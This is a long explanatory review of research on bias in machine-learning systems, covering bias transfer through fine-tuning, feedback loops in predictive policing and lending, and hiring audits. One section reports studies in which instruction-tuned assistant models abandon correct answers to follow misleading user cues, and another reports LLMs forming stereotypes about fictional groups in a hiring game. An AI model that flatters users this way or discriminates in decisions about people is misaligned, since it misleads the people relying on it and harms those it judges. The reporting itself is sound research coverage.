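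They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false positives, where the model predicts an attribute that is absent. After fine-tuning, the gender-trained model was no more biased than the other models on 7 of the 11 attributes, but it was more biased on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags.

The inherited bias mattered more when an attribute was strongly linked to gender in the new data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new images. The choice of pretrained model stopped mattering at around 512 images for earrings, but only at about 4,096 for eye bags, which are harder to see and were more strongly linked to gender.

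Wang and Russakovsky then deliberately varied the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up only 20% of the people with eye bags. MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, was fine-tuned on data with the same proportion and wrongly detected eye bags 46 percentage points more often on men than on women. The table shows the results of raising the proportion of women in the fine-tuning data while leaving the test images unchanged. AUC measures accuracy, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

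| Women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Excess false positives for men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Giving more weight to existing pictures instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less. At 40%, it left a difference of 17 points.

The same approach worked when the pretraining data contained too few examples of something. Models pretrained on ImageNet do badly on household objects from poorer countries, because most ImageNet pictures come from richer ones. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, an ImageNet model identified 8.4% of the objects in that collection, while a model pretrained on more diverse pictures identified 13.1%. When the diverse share of the fine-tuning images was raised to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, the ImageNet model identified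 21.7%.

This is the best evidence that adaptation can undo an inherited bias with little effort, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which bias they were looking for, had gender labels for every picture and retrained every layer of a fairly small network. A company fine-tuning a chatbot may have none of these advantages. Wang and Russakovsky also warn that other kinds of bias, such as stereotyped portrayals, may carry over differently.

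### A tendency that appears after pretraining

Post-training can also create biases that the base model barely showed. The clearest case is being swayed by misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Prakhar Gupta and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to the base and assistant versions of five models, with and without such cues. Seven kinds of cue pointed to a wrong answer, using user opinions, irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model. The researchers counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer with it.

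| Model | Switches, base version | Switches, assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts depend partly on how many questions each version could answer. The researchers also calculated rates for OLMo 2. The base model switched its answer on 5.3% of the questions it had got right, compared with 57.7% after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training and comes before any training on people's preferences between answers, so rewarding answers that please users can't be the main cause in this model.

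Qwen2.5 is an exception. Its developers used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up an assistant's habits. The researchers could not test whether it had.

All the models had seven to nine billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may behave differently. Following a hint differs from social bias, though something similar may happen with bias in hiring. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by models from ten providers and concludes that methods meant to improve a model's decisions may also introduce widespread biases.

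### New stereotypes formed in use

A model can even acquire a bias about groups that did not exist when its developers trained it. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job opening and one applicant from each group, recommends one of them, and learns whether that person was a good fit. A good fit earns a point. Applicants from every group are a good fit 90% of the time in every job, so group membership does not predict who will succeed.

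The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, with doctors and teachers in one, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. They measured how confined each group was to its own type of job, on a scale where 2 means complete segregation. People who played the game scored 0.84, and the models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models tended to score higher, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 1.83.

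Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. Existing prejudice can't explain it, because the groups are fictional. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had proposed the same explanation for stereotypes in people. Anyone who must choose repeatedly can exploit the option that has worked best so far or explore the others. Someone who explores too little may never discover that a poor first impression was wrong.

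For example, suppose a consultant always hires from the group with the highest estimated chance of success in doctor-type jobs. The consultant estimates each group's chance as (successes + 1) / (hires + 2), which gives 50% for a group with no record. Here is one possible run of ten such jobs, about as many as the game has of each type.

| Hire | Group and result | Tufa | Aima | Reku | Weki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
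| Start | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Tufa, fails | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Aima, succeeds | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Aima, succeeds | 33% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Aima, fails | 33% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 to 10 | Aima, succeeds each time | 33% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

After one Tufa doctor fails by bad luck, the consultant stops hiring Tufa doctors and so never learns that their true success rate is 90%. The consultant never tries a Reku or Weki doctor at all. An Aima doctor also fails, but only after two successes, so the consultant keeps hiring Aima. If a different group happens to succeed first as janitors, the consultant will keep hiring janitors from that group, and the city becomes segregated by job.

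Exploring would not have earned the consultant more points, because Aima doctors succeed 90% of the time, as doctors from any other group would. Only the applicants are harmed. An employer that checks only whether its hires succeed would see no problem.

The rule is a simplification, and an LLM need not calculate anything like it. But it fits what happened when Wu and colleagues changed the success rates in the game. If applicants succeed only 10% of the time, the consultant in the example is repeatedly disappointed and moves from group to group. GPT-4o, the fairest model under that condition, came close to assigning jobs at random. When the success rate for each job instead matched GPT-4o's own estimate of how many people could do it, from 6% to 87%, the model's score rose to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned before answering.

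Asking the models to be fair had a limited effect, but changing what earned points reduced bias much more. The researchers added a bonus of 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. After the second hire in the table, another Aima would be worth 0.67 + 0.5, or about 1.2 points, and a first Reku 0.5 + 1, or 1.5, so the consultant would switch. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the jobs more evenly than random choice would have, though Gemini remained biased. A real employer could not simply copy this, because US law generally forbids choosing whom to hire by ethnicity. If the groups did differ in, say, education, the bonus could also reduce the number of successful hires.

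Relevant information about individuals also helped. In a version of the game about settling refugees in Canadian cities, telling the models each person's age and education reduced segregation by 0.70 on average, while telling them hair colour and tattoo shape, which should not matter, reduced it by 0.42. Real recruiters have much more information than a group name, so the effect in practice is probably smaller than in the original game. They also wait months to find out whether a hire has worked out, and sometimes never do.

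The game did not change the models' parameters. The bias existed only in the record of earlier rounds, and a new conversation would start without it. But it could persist in a hiring system that keeps notes on past decisions. No test of the base model before deployment would have found it.

### Why the transfer studies disagree

The studies that found inherited bias and those that did not mostly tested different things.

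| Study | Model | Adaptation | New data about the bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Fills in blanks | Fine-tuning on a large dataset | Contained a similar bias | Changing the original bias had little effect |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Classifies images | Fine-tuning of every layer | Chosen to weaken the bias | Bias mostly overwritten |
| Salman and colleagues | Classifies images | Fine-tuning of some or all layers | None, in the main tests | Bias persisted |
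| Sivakumar and colleagues | Writes text | Prompting | Little or none | Pattern of bias persisted |

Differences in the amount and content of the new data explain much of the conflict. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned models on hundreds of thousands of biographies, while the Apple researchers changed no parameters and usually included three examples in the prompt.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze some layers. Freezing explains only part of the difference, because the planted bias also survived when Salman and colleagues retrained every layer, unless the new pictures contradicted it. That exception agrees with what Wang and Russakovsky found.

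The studies also used different measures. Sivakumar and colleagues compared answers to nearly the same question, which makes a high correlation more likely. Steed and colleagues compared a preference between pronouns with errors in classifying biographies, and found a correlation of 0.43. Measures this different would probably correlate less even if a model had passed on all of its bias.

More importantly, a correlation between two models' biases doesn't show that one causes the other. Steed and colleagues found that the pretrained model's bias resembled the classifier's, but changing the pretrained model had little effect, so they concluded that pretraining was not the main cause. The prompting studies didn't change pretraining, so they can't show what effect a fairer base model would have had.

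One of the interventions by Steed and colleagues may also have been too weak. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg reported in 2019 that subtracting gender from word embeddings mostly hides the bias, because words with similar associations stay close together. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* reports a benefit on later tasks from reducing bias by fine-tuning instead. The difference in method may explain why the two studies disagree about whether correcting a model before adaptation is worthwhile, but a weak method would not explain why models without any pretraining developed the same gaps on the biographies.

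Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. The prompting studies changed both the type of model and the method of adaptation, so it is unclear which made the difference. It is also unclear why post-training leaves stereotypes about professions and nationalities mostly in place but makes models far more likely to follow a misleading hint. This may be because instruction data contain many examples of taking the user's words seriously and few that bear on stereotypes, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

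Outsiders can't determine how much each stage of training contributes to bias in commercial models, because companies rarely release versions from different stages. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* calls on companies to give independent researchers access to those versions.

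## The view that feedback makes bias grow

A system that makes decisions about people also affects what data it will later have about them. An employer finds out how well people work only after hiring them, and a bank finds out whether people repay only after lending to them. If a model wrongly scores a group low, few of its members are hired or given loans, so developers who retrain the model on the results see little evidence of the error. People who emphasise feedback argue that this can make even a small bias last, and sometimes grow, whatever its original source. On this view, correcting a model once is not enough if the process around it keeps producing skewed data.

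The hiring game that Wu and colleagues gave to language models worked like this, with the record of earlier hires in place of training data. Similar loops can form when models learn from text that other models wrote, or when people adopt a model's judgements. The theory is best developed for loops that run through real-world decisions, particularly in policing and lending.

### A model of predictive policing

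Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known program, treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, each of which temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. The program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated rates of drug use. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues built a simple mathematical model to explain why.

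In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer is therefore more likely to patrol the district with more recorded crime, and only crimes found on patrol are added to the record.

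Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each district. The officer goes to A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B) and then records a crime with probability λ_A. The chance that the next new record comes from A is therefore

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

An unbiased record would give λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra factors n_A and n_B appear because past records determined where the officer went.

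If the two districts have equal crime rates, the formula reduces to n_A / (n_A + n_B), which is A's existing share of the records. Suppose that past over-policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. New records will then arrive in a ratio of 60 to 40 on average, so the bias persists but, on average, doesn't grow. In the long run, A's share settles at a random value from a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, which has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

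If the districts' crime rates differ, the district with more crime makes up a larger share of the new records than of the old ones, and its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share eventually approaches 100%, even if the rates are 10% and 11%.

To simplify, suppose a police department has 1,000 patrols a month and divides them between A and B in proportion to the crimes it recorded in each during only the month before. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B.

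| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

In month 2, the department correctly splits patrols between A and B at 10 to 11. After that, it mistakenly counts all of B's additional records as evidence of more crime, although some exist only because B had more patrols. So the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a factor of 1.1 every month, and after four years B has 99% of the patrols.

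In the original urn, old records never disappear, and the drift is far slower. Starting from 100 records in each district and following the average path, B would need about three trillion recorded crimes to reach a 90% share, so no city would reach the end state in the 10% and 11% result. A loop can matter within a few years only if crime rates differ more than this or the software discards old data, as PredPol does by training on a limited period.

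Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data from the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded drug crime. They removed 1% of the balls at random after each round to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on estimated drug use, the busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that patrols had discovered, it eventually sent every patrol there.

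### Correcting for where the patrols went

The correction divides each record by the probability that a patrol was in that district. In month 3 of the example, A's 45 records came from 45.2% of the patrols and B's 60 records came from 54.8%. Dividing gives about 100 and 110, which matches the true ratio. Survey researchers use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be in their sample.

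Ensign and colleagues' correction discards records at random. If police go to A 90% of the time and to B 10%, it discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could do it with a commercial program whose workings it can't see. In simulations of a year of policing with PredPol, the corrected predictions were noisy but stayed around the right ratio. The uncorrected predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not approach that ratio.

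The correction can't help a district that gets no patrols, because there are no records to weight. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime wherever they are. If they search more people in one district, its crime count will still be too high after weighting. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime does not track actual crime.

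Residents also report crimes, and their reports come from both districts regardless of where the patrols are. Suppose that reports and patrol discoveries each have half the weight. If B has a share y of the patrols, its records are then proportional to λ_B (1 + y), and A's are proportional to λ_A (2 − y). The split stops changing when

y / (1 − y) = (λ_B / λ_A) · (1 + y) / (2 − y)

With rates of 10% and 11%, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. With the Oakland figures, the busier district gets 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Reports weaken the feedback because patrols now affect only half of the evidence, but that half still reflects the extra patrols, so an error remains. The error is much smaller than in the model without reports, so the most alarming result depends on leaving reports out.

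### What happened in a simulation of Baltimore

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, tested the feedback loop with real crime records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive software around 2018. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends patrols wherever a simple map shows the most crime. The comparison is useful because a department that gives up predictive software must still decide where to send its officers, and will probably use the same records to do so.

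Each simulation covered 300 days and used either PredPol or one of two versions of hot-spot policing, one based on the past month's records and the other on at least a year's. The simulations were repeated in eight settings, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and reports from residents or no reports.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average shares of police. But with PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month version of hot-spot policing and in three with the longer one. PredPol was usually the fairest method over the 300 days, but might not be over a longer period.

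The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol mostly trended towards sending more police to Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and to White neighbourhoods when it used all crimes. The urn model predicts only that patrols will become concentrated somewhere, though many people have assumed that the software would always concentrate them in minority and low-income neighbourhoods, as Lum and Isaac found it did in Oakland.

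In some settings the racial gap shrank. Semsar and colleagues found that in these cases the trend shifted police towards the group that had fewer at the start. A longer simulation might have shown the gap closing and then reopening in the other direction.

The simulation also differs from the urn model, in which records rise in direct proportion to patrols. In the simulation, each officer has a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, so one officer detects 50% of crimes, two detect 75% and three detect 88%. Each extra officer adds fewer records than the last, which weakens the feedback loop. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the type of crime.

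Semsar and colleagues treat the crimes in the city's database as all the crimes that happened, so a neighbourhood that police neglected in the past looks safe from the start. They also ignore any deterrent effect of patrols and assume that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes, although reporting rates actually vary. They describe a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others, in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got too few predicted hot spots, even though the software used no data from patrols.

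### Other kinds of loop, including one that reduces bias

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops they describe by what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | Groups missing from the data |
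| Individual | What a person is actually like | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Real differences between groups that result from past treatment |
| Feature | The recorded information about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Errors in measuring people |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Errors in measuring people |
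| Model | The data used for retraining | Police discover crimes only where they patrol | Groups missing from the data |

A single system can contain several of these loops. A bank's decision may change a customer's finances, credit score and willingness to apply again, as well as the data the bank uses to retrain its model.

Some feedback loops reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that recommends a video to users from two groups. In one version, both groups were equally interested in the video, but the platform's data initially understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As users responded to the recommendations, their clicks corrected the estimates, and the difference fell to about zero.

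In another version, the second group really was less interested, and users who did not get the recommendation left. The platform replaced each of them with a new user, who was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89.

The outcome depends on whether the system keeps receiving evidence about people it has underestimated. In the version that corrected itself, the platform observed users' responses after each round and added them to its data. In the other version, the platform could not observe the people it had served badly because they were no longer there.

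Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated a similar process with a million film ratings, about three quarters of them from men. Over 20 rounds, all three algorithms recommended popular films more and more often. Women's recorded tastes changed more than men's and moved towards the original average of the mostly male user base. But the simulated users chose films by their position in the list, whether or not they would have liked them. Real users can ignore a bad recommendation, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect.

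### How a fair lending rule can do harm later

Some decisions change people's circumstances, so a rule that treats two groups equally today may leave them less equal later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show this with a model of lending. A borrower who repays gains c₊ points of credit score, and one who defaults loses c₋ points. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected change in score is

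p c₊ − (1 − p) c₋

Suppose that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank five times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank needs a higher chance, above five sixths (about 83%), to expect a profit.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank first approves the applicants most likely to repay.

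| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 80 | +4.9 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

A bank interested only in profit approves 20 people from a disadvantaged group. A rule that makes it approve 50 reduces its profit but helps the group. If it has to approve 80, perhaps because it approves 80% of another group, the disadvantaged group gains less than it would have without the rule. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. If the bank has to approve everyone, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

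Requiring equal true positive rates can also lower a group's average score, although in some cases it avoids a drop that requiring equal approval rates would cause. In this model, a profit-seeking bank never lowers the average as long as its break-even point is at least as high as the borrowers'.

All of this assumes the bank estimates repayment correctly. If the last 50 applicants actually have a 70% chance of repaying, each gains 7.5 points on average from a loan, and approving all 100 people raises the group's average by 19.9 points. Liu and colleagues show more generally that when a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, fairness rules lower the group's average under fewer conditions. The case against such a rule is therefore weakest where the bank's data are most likely to be biased.

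The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejection leaves the applicant's score unchanged. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a similar model to show that a fairer rule can later turn out better for the bank as well. Lending to someone at the bank's break-even point costs it nothing on average. A borrower who repays becomes a more reliable customer in the next round, and the bank can reject the next application from one who defaults. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore be profitable over time.

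They tested this with US credit-score data, assuming that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, and that a rejected applicant loses 50. Under a rule that protects the worse-off group, the bank did better in the next round when it lowered the minimum score for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the minimum for white applicants unchanged. A rule that equalises the groups also made the bank reject more white applicants, and under that rule the bank did best when it gave fairness no weight. US law may forbid a lender to set different minimum scores by race.

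Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a bank's decisions can become more accurate because its applicants have become less creditworthy. They assumed that repaying does not raise a score and that defaulting lowers it by 150 points. Under those assumptions, approving more Black applicants made the bank's later decisions more accurate, because rejecting people was more often correct after they had defaulted. A lender that tracks only its model's accuracy would count the change as an improvement.

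The choice of what to equalise seems to matter a great deal over many rounds of decisions. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, who started with less wealth than the men. They used a learning algorithm that accounts for how applicants respond to its decisions. When it maximised only profit, the final wealth gap between men and women averaged 1,181. Penalising unequal approval of creditworthy applicants reduced the gap only to 1,087, while penalising the wealth gap itself reduced it to 47 and earned about two thirds of the maximum profit.

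The approval rule did little because it covered only people who applied. In the simulator, wealthier groups apply more, and an approval encourages further applications. More and more women stopped applying, and treating the remaining women equally was enough to satisfy the rule. Palit and colleagues call this the delayed impact of fairness, but it differs from the process Liu and colleagues described, because a default in this simulator does not harm the borrower. How much the effect matters in practice depends on how strongly rejections discourage real applicants, which was assumed in the simulation rather than measured.

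### When a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts

A bank also has trouble checking its own fairness because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose that 50 men and 50 women would repay a loan, and a bank approves 40 of those men and 20 of those women. The true positive rates are 80% and 40%, an equal-opportunity gap of 40 percentage points. But the bank only learns who repays among the people it approved, so the true positive rate it measures is 100% for both groups, and the gap it measures is zero. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this measured gap is zero for any lending rule.

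In the lending simulation, this made three existing methods with fairness constraints almost useless. They left true gaps of 30 to 41 points, compared with 38 points for a method that only maximised the lender's reward.

The bank can use a second model to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the measured gap. For the difference between two groups in the share who would repay,

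measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the bank rejects and e is the average error in the predictions for those people. If the bank rejects 60% of women and underestimates their repayment rate by 10 points, but makes no error for men, the measured gap is off by 6 points. The more of a group the bank rejects, the more the measurement depends on guesses.

Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this error in two ways. They weight past applicants by how likely the bank was to accept them, much as the policing correction weights records by how likely a patrol was. They also push the lender to accept some applicants it is unsure about, so that it keeps learning about people like those it rejects. In the lending simulation, their method brought the true gap down to 3 points, compared with 5 points for a method that had access to everyone's true outcome. The lender's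 average gain was about 60% smaller than when it only maximised reward.

The results were weaker in a simulation of admissions to a preparatory course for a Brazilian school exam. No method brought the gap in students' chances of passing down to the target of 5 points, and the best got it to 12. The admission decisions had only a limited effect on those chances.

Accepting uncertain applicants can also harm the people involved. In Liu and colleagues' model, lending to someone who is likely to default lowers that person's expected score. In bail decisions, the same approach could mean releasing or jailing people partly by chance, which few courts would accept. However, exploration may not need to include the riskiest cases. When Valdrighi and colleagues changed their method to reject everyone whose chance of acceptance would otherwise have been below 25%, the gap in the lending simulation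 was still only 5 points.

### How little of this comes from the field

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Even when the starting data are real, as in the Baltimore and credit-score studies, the researchers chose the rules for how people and records respond to decisions, and those rules largely determine whether bias grows. The work shows that a loop can preserve or enlarge a bias under certain assumptions, but not how often deployed systems meet those assumptions.

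One exception is a randomised trial that Jeffrey Brantingham, who helped develop the model behind PredPol, ran with colleagues in Los Angeles. An algorithm chose the places to patrol on some days, and human analysts chose them on others. Semsar and colleagues report that the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of day. This is evidence against a large immediate increase in bias when software replaces analysts. But the trial did not track where patrols became concentrated over years of use, and it could not reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared.

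Better data are hard to get. Mansoury and colleagues used simulation because they had no access to a real platform. According to Palit and colleagues, standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under a single acceptance rule, so they can't show how the same people would have responded to a different rule. Testing a harmful rule on real borrowers would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

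## The view that biased models are easier to correct than biased people

Anyone with access to a lending model can run it on invented borrowers as often as they like, without harming a real one. For this reason, some economists and lawyers conclude that bias in a model is easier to deal with than bias in a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues make the fullest case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They argue that, with the right regulation, investigators can find out whether a model discriminates, and why, far more easily than with a person, though they don't claim that models are fair.

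### Questioning a manager and questioning a model

A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know what influenced the decision. Saying that an applicant "seemed like a good worker" could mean almost anything. The manager also can't reliably say what would have happened if the same résumé had had a different name on it. Statistics help only when there are many similar decisions to compare. If a firm has made ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, there will be too few similar applicants to show whether it treated them equally.

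An investigator can test a model for bias by changing one detail of an application and running it again. This doesn't require understanding the code, which reveals little about what a trained model will do. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, a legal paper from 2025, concludes that examining a model almost certainly costs less than examining human decision-makers.

An investigator can also look at how developers built the model. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that produces the screener from past data. People choose which outcome the trainer should predict, what information about applicants it can use, and how it should learn, including which past cases it should use. If the company keeps records of these choices, an investigator can change each one and see how much of the difference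 between groups it explains.

Suppose a data-entry firm trains a model to predict how many hours people will work, and the model selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply. An investigator retrains it to predict how much data people will enter, and it now selects 30% of the men and 26% of the women. The choice of outcome therefore accounted for six points of the original ten-point gap. The firm then has to explain why it wanted long hours rather than output, and few people will believe the explanation if its performance reviews have always rewarded output.

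A model can sometimes correct for people's prejudice. Suppose teachers rate Black students one point lower in recommendation letters than equally able white students. A model trained on these ratings, students' race and their later college grades can learn that a Black student rated 7 does as well in college as a white student rated 8. The adjustment requires data on race, and discrimination law often discourages using race, even for this purpose. It also works only if the college grades are fair.

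Once developers have found a bias in a model, a single correction changes all its later decisions. Mullainathan's newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) contrasts this with training people to overcome implicit bias, which seems to have a modest effect at best.

Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind models that learn from a stored dataset to predict one stated outcome, such as sales. Their argument applies less well to a language model that screens résumés. An investigator can still change the name on a résumé and run the model again, but the model's pretraining objective was to predict text, so the objective does not show what the model treats as a sign of a good applicant. Outsiders can rarely see the training data, and hardly any could afford to repeat the training.

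### How biased employers are

Comparing biased models with biased people requires a measure of how much people discriminate. One of the best is in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

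Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, so the average company in the study would pass the four-fifths rule.

The racial gap also varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified with high confidence 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. They found no significant average difference between men and women because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

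It took an experiment of this size to identify those companies, and even this one can't show why any one applicant heard nothing. This supports the claim that human bias is hard to detect. But the results suggest that employers can reduce bias without changing anyone's mind. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, and federal contractors tended to have smaller ones too. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to judge how far an organisation can improve by the weak results of implicit-bias training.

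### A health-care score that predicted the wrong thing

The best example of finding and repairing bias in a working system is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues, including Powers and Mullainathan, studied the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Their access was unusually good because they knew what data went into the score and what it was meant to predict, and they had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

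Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the score predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because poverty makes it harder to get care, and partly because of how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust them.

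The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with a different measure of need. Two obvious checks would have missed it. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested only those predictions would have found almost no bias. The model also did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race and running it again would not have changed the score.

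They then trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when a different model predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

A better-known figure from the study is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict in advance, so the figure is more useful for measuring the problem than for forecasting what retraining can achieve.

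The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec reported that retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Later researchers have made this kind of error easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could use the records of 1,024 patients to identify cost as the biased outcome and help choose a fairer one.

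Doctors corrected much less of the bias. They decided which of the other patients to enrol, and could consider information the score left out. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

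This is strong evidence that developers can repair a model quickly once they know what is wrong. But the repair was easy partly because the hospital already had a better measure of need in its records. An employer whose only record of good work is managers' ratings may have no better data to train a model on.

### What audits of language models find

If models are easy to correct, newer ones should show less bias than older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using a method based on that of Kline and colleagues. They gave 14 language models about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. For each applicant, the model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. A similar test compared men and women. The table shows some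 of the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Advantage of white over Black names | Advantage of men over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
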